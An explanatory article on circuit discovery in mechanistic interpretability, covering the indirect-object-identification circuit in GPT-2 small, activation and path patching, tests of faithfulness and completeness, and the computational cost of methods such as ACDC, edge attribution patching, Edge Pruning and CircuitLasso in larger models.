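# Scalability limits and unclear boundaries of circuits in neural networks

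## What a circuit is and how one is found

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research, try to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A whole language model is too complex to explain at once, so researchers usually choose one behaviour, such as completing a particular kind of sentence, and look for the part of the network that accounts for it. They call this part a circuit, and the search for it circuit discovery.

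In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known circuit, which they found by hand in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their reasons for studying circuits include predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs and finding and fixing its errors. Both uses require identifying the right part of the network and knowing where it ends.

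### The network as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. The residual stream starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token, and each layer adds to it.

Attention heads and MLP blocks both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At a given position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, collects information from the positions with high weights (the head "attends to" them), and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP block reads the stream at a single position, passes it through a layer of neurons, and adds the result back there. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score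 for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

Since every step is an addition, the stream at the end is simply a sum:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The same holds partway up. A head in the tenth layer reads a sum that still contains whatever a head in the second layer put there, unless something in between has cancelled it by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues express this with what they call virtual weights. Let W_out be the matrix through which an early component adds to the stream, and W_in the matrix through which a later component reads it. The product W_in·W_out then describes how much of the first component's output the second one picks up, however many layers lie between them. (They set aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which complicates the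 algebra without changing the picture much.)

If we draw the network as a computational graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input, the graph is very dense because every component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) adds a node for the input and one for the logits, which gives 158 nodes, and counts roughly 32,000 edges. For example, a head in the last layer receives the outputs of 144 earlier nodes (the embedding, 132 heads and 11 MLP blocks). Each output can reach the head through three separate inputs (the query and key, which together set its attention weights, and the value, which determines what it copies), so 432 edges end at that one head.

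A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Finding one means deciding which few of the 32,000 edges or 158 nodes matter for a given behaviour.

### Patching, with one example

Wang and colleagues studied a behaviour they call indirect object identification, or IOI. One of their examples breaks off after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong name is "John", the subject. They score the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

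Which components produce that 3.56? The standard tool for finding out is activation patching, and it takes three runs of the model:

1. The clean run. Run the model on the IOI sentence and record the output of every component, along with the logit difference.
2. The corrupted run. Run it on a sentence with the same grammar from which the crucial information is missing, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Record every output again.
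3. The patched run. Run the clean sentence once more, but replace the output of one chosen head with the output that head had in the corrupted run. Everything downstream recomputes as usual.

If the logit difference falls sharply in the third run, the behaviour depends on something the chosen head was carrying. If it barely changes, the head was either irrelevant or replaceable. The experimenter then repeats the third run for the next head.

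One can also patch a clean output into a corrupted run to see whether it restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and the first version noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose the output needs both of two heads, A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either head is enough on its own, noising only A changes nothing because B still works, whereas denoising either head restores the behaviour and so finds both. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss real parts of the mechanism.

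The choice of corrupted sentence matters just as much, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. If the corrupted sentence keeps "Mary and John" and swaps only who gives the drink, the experiment finds components that depend on the roles of the two names. It misses components that would behave the same way for any pair of names.

Removing a component's contribution is called ablation, and copying from a corrupted run is one of three common kinds. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of sentences, which keeps what those sentences have in common and erases what varies. The choice of set therefore matters. Wang and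 colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task. Interchange ablation uses the component's output on one other input, as in the patched run above. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the network into states that no real input would produce.

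### The circuit for IOI

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that occur twice and saying the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups. The table lists each head by layer and number, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has already occurred |
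| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repeated name by a second route, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the repetition signal to the end of the sentence and steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
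| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the same with the sign reversed, lowering the score of the right name |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

They found these groups by starting at the output and working backwards. They used path patching, a narrower form of patching in which the corrupted value travels only along the direct route from one head to a chosen target, while all other heads stay frozen at their clean outputs. With the logits as the target, three heads stood out for raising the logit difference and two for lowering it. The three that raised it attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. These heads copy names. When the researchers fed names straight into the part of these heads that writes output, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of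 the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers next targeted what determined the attention of the name-copying heads, which led them to the four S-Inhibition Heads, and they continued in this way back to the early layers.

The analysis is persuasive but has gaps. The circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP block running, and when they removed all the MLP blocks after the first, the model could no longer do the task. They also interpreted each head from measurements taken at one place at a time. Combining such measurements into a circuit diagram requires assuming that a head's effect stays the same when a head upstream of it changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching single places cannot in general check this assumption. They tested the missing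 combinations on a link from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover Head, and the Name Mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat the result as exploratory, but the assumption seems safe enough on this link.

### Testing a circuit

Researchers use several criteria to judge whether these 26 heads are the circuit for IOI, and the heads meet some criteria much better than others.

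Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues compared the full model's average logit difference, 3.56, with that of the circuit alone. The gap was 0.46, or 13%, so they say that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Others compare the whole distribution over next tokens instead of two logits. Khadka, for example, measures the divergence between the circuit's distribution and the model's, rescaled so that a perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0.

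A circuit is sufficient if it alone preserves the behaviour. The usual evidence for this is a high faithfulness score, but it is less obvious how high the score must be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) addresses this question with statistical tests. Under the strict test, the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outscore each other on a random sentence, and the IOI circuit fails. The lenient test requires only that the circuit beat random ones, which the IOI circuit does easily, even when the random circuits are 90% of the size of the whole model.

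A circuit is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. The IOI circuit again fails the strict version of this test, which requires the scores of the remaining model to be statistically independent of the full model's scores. It passes the lenient version, since removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. However, when Shi and colleagues used interchange ablation, removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This effect disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

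A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, and either can do the task alone, a circuit containing only one of them reproduces the behaviour in full. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, meaning that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Their test removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the model M, then compares their task performance F. The difference |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit. In the example, when K is the entire sub-circuit that was found, removing it leaves the circuit empty, but the model can still do the task using the other sub-circuit. The resulting large difference shows that the circuit is incomplete.

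With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. But a greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap, reached a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could describe what the circuit was missing.

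Minimality means that every part of the circuit is needed for the behaviour. Redundancy makes this hard to test as well, since a head with a backup looks useless until the backup is removed. Wang and colleagues therefore allow some other heads to be removed first. With the other three S-Inhibition Heads removed, for example, removing head 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, so that head clearly contributes. The weakest heads barely pass, and removing head 11.9 under favourable conditions lowers the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41. This is a lenient test. Shi and colleagues used a stricter one on edges, comparing the effect of removing each edge with that of removing an irrelevant edge added at random. The IOI circuit is not minimal by their test, and they could delete about 20% of its edges with little effect on its faithfulness. Many researchers don't claim minimality.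 Heimersheim and Nanda describe the common practice as showing that a set of components is sufficient, without claiming that it is the smallest such set.

### The workflow, and who makes the choices

Conmy and colleagues looked back over the IOI study and others like it and found the same three steps in each:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. For IOI these were the name-completion sentences and the logit difference.
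2. Choose the units, and so the graph. Wang and colleagues took each attention head at each token position as a node.
3. Patch repeatedly, removing every node or edge that the metric can do without. What is left is the circuit.

Researchers then repeat these steps with a slightly different dataset or finer units until the explanation satisfies them, and work out what each surviving component does. The third step is laborious and mechanical, so Conmy and colleagues automated it with their algorithm, ACDC. Researchers now usually test such algorithms on IOI. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the literature and compares the heads that six algorithms find with the groups in the table above.

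A person still makes the first two choices, and an algorithm that automates the third step depends on them. The logit difference compares only two names, and by that measure GPT-2 small is nearly perfect at IOI. Yet the model gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), using its own prompts and scoring, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Explaining the model's failures requires a different metric from explaining its successes, and may well lead to a different circuit.

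### Units smaller than a component

Heads and MLP blocks are convenient units, but each may have more than one job. A layer can store more separate properties of the input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and there is good reason to expect it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a fifty-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one, and all of them have to pass information through it. Many researchers therefore prefer to work with features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one property of the input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats the feature as the basic unit of information in a network. To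 find features, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rebuilds a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very long list. The directions on the list are the candidate features. A transcoder is similar, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block, with features in place of neurons. A circuit drawn in features may be easier to read than one drawn in heads, but it has far more nodes.

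### Cost and boundaries

Size is the first problem in finding circuits in models larger than GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small has 32,000 edges, so testing each one once takes 32,000 patched runs per prompt, and the result for one edge can depend on which others have already been removed. Larger models have many more edges, and dividing a model into finer units multiplies the number again. Researchers must then work out what the remaining parts do. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how models of three to four billion parameters pick up invented labels from examples in the prompt. The circuit needed about twenty heads for one role, about ninety for another and about two dozen for a third, and many of these heads were individually so weak that the paper could describe them only as a group.

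The other problem is deciding where a circuit ends. Every component can feed every later one, and measured effects decrease gradually from large to negligible, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Wang and colleagues included backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They also tested a simpler circuit with only 13 of their 26 heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, but they rejected the simpler circuit because it did worse on completeness. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and their definition acknowledges that the resulting subgraph depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness.

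## The cost of searching for a circuit

### ACDC, one edge at a time

ACDC, the algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts from the whole computational graph and deletes edges until only the useful ones are left. The user supplies prompts that bring out the behaviour, a corrupted partner for each prompt, and a threshold τ. To judge a subgraph H, ACDC runs the model on a clean prompt while every edge outside H carries its value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the resulting next-token distribution with that of the full model G, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

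D(G‖H) = Σ p_G(y) · log( p_G(y) / p_H(y) )

The sum runs over all tokens y in the vocabulary, and ACDC averages the result over the prompts. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the subgraph's predictions move away from the model's.

The algorithm itself takes only a few lines:

1. Set H equal to the full graph G.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
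3. Take the next node v on the list and go through the edges that enter it, one at a time.
4. For an edge from w to v, let H_new be H without that edge. Run the model and compute D(G‖H_new).
5. If D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) is less than τ, make the removal permanent by replacing H with H_new. Otherwise keep the edge.
6. When the list is finished, return H.

Working backwards from the output saves some effort. A node that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so the search can remove the edges into it without testing them.

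Step 5 measures the rise in divergence relative to the current subgraph, not the full model, so small increases can add up to a total divergence of as much as 10,000τ after 10,000 removals. The order of the tests can also matter, since ACDC removes whichever of two redundant heads it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found in one case that the order of a node's incoming edges changed their results.

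ACDC was tested on several behaviours that researchers had already worked out by hand. One was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should complete the year with two digits above 17. The corrupted prompts use a start year ending in 01, so almost any two-digit ending would be correct. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges. The earlier manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in its circuit. ACDC did less well on IOI, where it missed the Negative Name Mover Heads with the logit difference as its metric. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

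### How the cost grows

Every test in step 4 takes a forward pass on each prompt, so the number of edges sets an upper limit on the number of passes. That number follows from the shape of the model. Take a model with L layers and H heads per layer, and count the layers from zero. A head in layer l can receive 1 + l(H+1) earlier outputs: the embedding, plus H heads and one MLP block from each layer below. Each output can arrive through the query, key or value input, which triples the count. An MLP block has a single input and also receives the H heads of its own layer. The logits receive everything. Adding these up over all layers gives

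edges = 3H·[L + (H+1)·L(L−1)/2] + (H+1)·[L + L(L−1)/2] + [1 + L(H+1)]

where the three terms count the edges into heads, MLP blocks and logits. For GPT-2 small they come to 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491, the figure that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give for that model. The heads account for nearly all of it, so a good approximation is 1.5 × H² × L².

A forward pass also costs more in a larger model, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The cost of an ACDC search therefore grows with the product of the two factors:

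| Model | Layers, heads per layer | Edges | Edges relative to GPT-2 small | Cost of one pass, relative | Cost of the search, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) | 12, 12 | 32,491 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40, 40 | 3.88 million | 119 | 111 | about 13,000 |
| A model of about 70 billion parameters | 80, 64 | 39.7 million | 1,221 | about 600 | about 730,000 |

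If the width of each head stays fixed, doubling both the layers and the heads per layer multiplies the number of edges by 16 and the compute per pass by about 8, so the search takes about 128 times as much compute.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC took 18,783 seconds, a little over five hours, to search GPT-2 small with 200 IOI prompts on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Scaled up by the factors in the table, the same search would take nearly eight years for CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta, and more than four hundred years for the largest model. These figures are crude, since a GPU handles large models more efficiently than small ones and researchers can use many GPUs at once, but neither advantage would offset a factor of several hundred thousand.

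### Scoring every edge at once

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects of patching instead of measuring them. The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. Let F be the metric, for instance the logit difference, viewed as a function of a single activation a while everything else about the input stays the same. Patching replaces the clean value a with the corrupted value a′, and its exact effect is F(a′) − F(a). Expanding F around a gives

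F(a′) = F(a) + (a′ − a)·∇F(a) + higher-order terms

If a′ is close to a, or F is close to a straight line between them, the higher-order terms are small. Dropping them leaves the attribution score:

F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a)·∇F(a)

A forward pass on the corrupted prompt supplies a′ for every activation in the network, and a forward pass on the clean prompt supplies every a. One backward pass then supplies every gradient, because backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients when a network is trained, works out the derivative with respect to each activation on its way down. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score everything. (Nanda patched clean values into the corrupted run, so he took the gradient there, but the algebra is the same.)

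Attribution patching saves a great deal of compute when the patching is fine-grained. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes, or 30,000 times less. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible experimenter would patch whole layers first and subdivide only the important ones. He recommends the method for generating hypotheses to check by other means, and found it decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

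Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. Since a node's input is the sum of all the outputs that reach it, corrupting the edge from u to v shifts the input of v by z′_u − z_u, the difference between the corrupted and clean outputs of u. The score of the edge is then

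score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u)·∇_v F

where ∇_v F is the gradient with respect to the input of v. The same gradient serves all the edges into v, and each score takes only one multiplication of two vectors. EAP averages the absolute scores over the prompt pairs and keeps the k highest-scoring edges.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks, counting how many edges of the published manual circuits each method recovered and how many other edges it included. EAP did better on two tasks, even though its scores were poor estimates of the true effects of patching edges. On a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, in a small transformer where exact patching was feasible, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and overstated them by about a factor of two on average. EAP could still do well because it only needs to rank the important edges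 near the top. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the manual circuits are also an imperfect standard for comparison.

### Important edges with scores near zero

An unimportant edge with a high score does little harm, because the experimenter can properly patch the highest-scoring edges and discard any that fail. An important edge with a score near zero is a worse problem, because finding it would mean going back to patching every edge. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces such false negatives to two causes.

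A linear estimate of how much a corruption changes a head's attention can be far too small when the attention is saturated. A head turns its query–key scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which flattens out when one score is much higher than the rest. For example, if a head attends to two positions and scores one of them 8 points higher in the clean run, its attention weight there is 0.9997 and the slope of the softmax is only 0.000335. If corrupting the key brings the gap down to zero, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.4997. The linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.000335, or about 0.0027, which is nearly two hundred times too small.

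The other source of error is cancellation. A node can affect the output both directly and through later nodes, and these two effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes it to −0.99 and the total to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues address both problems in a method called AtP\*. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly after the patch and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the softmax example, the estimate then uses the correct drop of 0.4997. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. For cancellation, they use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute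 values of the resulting scores. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the indirect effect, only the direct effect of 1.00 remains, which raises the average. GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Most of the improvement for attention came from the first remedy. GradDrop raised the ranking of a few neurons that plain attribution patching had placed far too low. The researchers checked the three worst of these for signs of cancellation, and in two the direct effect was more than five times the total, which fits their account. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had some other cause, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled each other. Cancellation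 also tends to depend on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

Hanna and colleagues took a different route with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which words of an input matter. EAP uses the gradient at the clean input only. EAP-IG averages it over m points on the straight line between the corrupted input x′ and the clean input x:

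score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u)·(1/m) Σ ∇_v F( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ), for k = 1, …, m

The inputs here are embeddings, because sentences can't be blended directly. If the score gap in the softmax example moves evenly from 0 to 8 along the line, five points give an estimate of 0.30. This is still below the true value of 0.4997, but about a hundred times larger than the previous estimate. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough in practice, so EAP-IG should take about five times as long as EAP.

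Averaging along the line also makes KL divergence usable as the metric, which plain EAP does not allow. In the clean run, the model's distribution has zero divergence from itself, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. At the blended inputs, the gradient is generally not zero.

Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness rather than by agreement with manual circuits, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP and EAP-IG differed most on subject–verb agreement, where the model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with a plural verb. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges they were empty, because the chosen edges formed no path from input to output. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, and no circuit for this task was faithful without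 that edge. On IOI, EAP-IG did not improve on EAP. When the metric was logit difference, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference a′ − a but multiply it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer, under rules meant to keep the total constant. Several of the rules treat a nonlinear factor as a fixed number during the backward pass. For example, the rule for layer normalisation fixes the factor by which the layer rescales its input. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the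 same as ordinary attribution patching.

They compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's scores had almost no correlation with the exact effects (0.006), while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP improved most on attribution patching for MLP outputs and the residual stream. It is less clear how much RelP helps with saturated attention, because one of its rules holds the attention weights fixed. Where researchers apply that rule, the calculation omits the effects of queries and keys on those weights.

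### Learning which edges to keep

The attribution methods score each edge as though all the others were in place. Bhaskar and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their method, Edge Pruning, attaches a number z between 0 and 1 to every edge and adjusts all the numbers together by gradient descent, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The input to a node v becomes

input of v = Σ [ z_uv · (clean output of u) + (1 − z_uv) · (corrupted output of u) ]

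with the sum running over all earlier nodes u. An edge with z = 1 works normally, an edge with z = 0 carries only its corrupted value, and anything in between is a blend. Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target, which rises gradually from zero. The masks come from a probability distribution that puts much of its weight on exactly 0 and exactly 1, which discourages blends. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a mask for each node, because with edge masks alone the training had trouble removing enough edges. At the end, a cutoff rounds every z to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit.

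They compared the three methods on the IOI task with GPT-2 small. Each circuit left out about 96.6% of the edges, and every run used one H100. Lower divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | 200 prompts: divergence, time | 400 prompts: divergence, time | 100,000 prompts: divergence, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92, 18,783 s | 0.88, 40,759 s | not run |
| EAP | 3.47, 21 s | 3.66, 43 s | 3.78, 12,260 s |
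| Edge Pruning | 0.25, 2,756 s | 0.22, 2,931 s | 0.20, 3,042 s |

Picking one of the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69. By that standard, ACDC's circuits were bad and EAP's were much worse, and more prompts did not improve EAP's. Edge Pruning took about 130 times as long as EAP on 200 prompts but found a far better circuit. Its running time barely rises with the number of prompts because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the training at 3,000 steps of 32 prompts each. That is enough to go through nearly all of 100,000 prompts once, and with that many prompts Edge Pruning was the fastest of the three methods.

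Edge Pruning uses a lot of memory because it puts a separate mask on every edge. Each node then reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store all of them, whereas an ordinary transformer only has to keep their running sum in the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, this fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a typical run takes about 45 minutes. For CodeLlama-13B, each run took 32 H100s, 600 gigabytes of RAM and about 35 hours, or about 1,120 GPU-hours per circuit, even though the prompts were no longer than 72 tokens. The two circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found this way each contained less than 0.04% of the model's edges. They acknowledge that Edge Pruning may need more GPU memory than approximate methods, especially at this scale.

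### Combining and replacing the methods

Since EAP is fast and ACDC is thorough, one can use EAP to discard most of the edges and ACDC to test the rest. Syed and colleagues tried this on the Python documentation task and recovered the known circuit better than with EAP alone. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running EAP before Edge Pruning for the same reason. In any such hybrid, the first stage can discard an edge with a falsely low score, and the second stage then never tests it. Keeping more edges in the first stage lowers this risk but makes the second stage slower. Keeping 5% of CodeLlama-13B's edges, for example, would still leave 194,000 to test.

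Kramár and colleagues offer a partial check for nodes that the initial scores missed. They set aside the highest-scoring nodes, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the results for subsets that contain a given node with the results for those that do not. They then calculate an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any overlooked node. The check needs the least computation when the behaviour covers many prompts, since each random subset can use a different prompt.

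*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes a search that patches sets of heads instead of single ones, to account for interactions between them.

Scoring every possible set of heads exactly would take twice as many passes for each extra head. The search therefore draws a fixed number of sets at each of a fixed number of steps, so the user chooses the total amount of computation in advance, regardless of how many heads the model has. According to the paper, the computation needed for gradient approximations also doesn't depend on the number of heads, but the circuits they find score worse.

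Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, then carries both parts through the layers by algebraic rules, without patching or gradients. The size of the first part at a later component measures the source's contribution there. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) extends the technique to transformers and uses it to search for circuits. In the paper's comparison, ACDC was the least efficient method, often taking hours to find a circuit, and it did not recover known circuits any better across the tasks.

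CircuitLasso goes further and does not intervene on the model at all. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, run the model on many inputs, record the activations, and fit a linear regression that predicts the activations at a later place from those at an earlier one:

minimise ‖Z_later − Aᵀ·Z_earlier‖² + λ·‖A‖₁

Each entry of the matrix A represents a possible edge. The second term, the lasso penalty, grows with the absolute value of every entry, which drives most of them to exactly zero. The nonzero entries are the edges of the circuit. The method needs one forward pass per input and no backward pass.

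Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 cases, made up of the IOI task and small transformers that other researchers had trained to contain a known circuit. They counted the edges that were missing from each recovered circuit or wrongly included in it. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, EAP-IG 2.98 and EAP 3.61, so the three were about equally accurate. About four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges. It took 16.3 seconds per case, compared with 49.1 for EAP-IG and 33.7 for EAP.

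That saving is useful, but an edge in CircuitLasso is weaker evidence of causal influence than an edge in ACDC. Regression picks up activations that vary together, whether or not one influences the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect it arises because the two kinds of word often occur in the same sentences. They present the result as a map of dependencies and warn against reading its weights as exact causal effects. A researcher would still have to patch the edges found by regression to learn which ones the model uses.

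### Smaller units, many more edges

All the edge counts so far treat heads and MLP blocks as the nodes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models of two to four billion parameters using both these units and individual MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 nodes when the units are heads and MLP blocks, and 300 to 1,000 times as many (229,376 to 350,208) when the units are neurons.

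The number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. A model with 229,376 neurons in 28 equal layers has about 25 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Attribution patching can score them all in three passes per prompt pair, but storing the scores at four bytes each would take about 100 gigabytes. Li and Subramani avoid this by scoring neurons instead of edges, then including every edge between the neurons they select. Their method identifies neurons that matter but doesn't test which connections between them matter.

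The numbers are even larger when each neuron counts as a separate node at every position in the prompt. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt. Exact patching would need a forward pass for each node.

Features raise the same difficulty. With 16,384 features per layer, there are 268 million possible edges between two layers. Yin and colleagues point out that a method like Edge Pruning would need a trainable mask for each edge. The computation for their own regression also grows with the square of the number of features, though each step requires much less computation.

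Researchers reduce the computation these searches need by examining only part of the graph. *CircuitSteer* (2026), a method for changing a model's behaviour using feature circuits, searches only between neighbouring layers that have autoencoders. For Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 16,384 features in each autoencoder, it searched three such pairs of layers in about 38 seconds on one GPU, using 500 examples. In an experiment on removing gender bias from a classifier that guesses people's professions, Yin and colleagues ranked the features of a single layer by their link to the prediction. This took 107 seconds in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 seconds for an earlier method based on patching. Neither search covers connections among all layers of the model, which an edge count for a complete circuit would include.

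### The costs that remain

The number of passes no longer limits the search for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. EAP takes three passes per prompt pair whether the model has 32,000 edges or 40 million. Each pass takes more compute in the larger model, but so does any other use of that model.

Those three passes produce only estimates, and estimates from different methods disagree. Li and Subramani ran both EAP-IG and RelP on the same models and tasks and found that the two methods' scores for the same components were only weakly correlated. When they built a circuit from each method's scores, on average only 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Unless the model has several circuits that are adequate for the task, at least one of the methods must be ranking many components wrongly. Exact patching could help resolve the disagreement for a short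 list of components, but patching every component would require the computation that the estimates were meant to avoid.

Even exact scores would leave some of the error, because they also test one edge at a time. In experiments by Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG with KL divergence, rather than exact patching, found the most faithful circuit for one of the six tasks, naming the category a word belongs to. They advise some caution, since the circuit may have done well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. Edge Pruning deals with interactions between edges directly, but it needs more memory.

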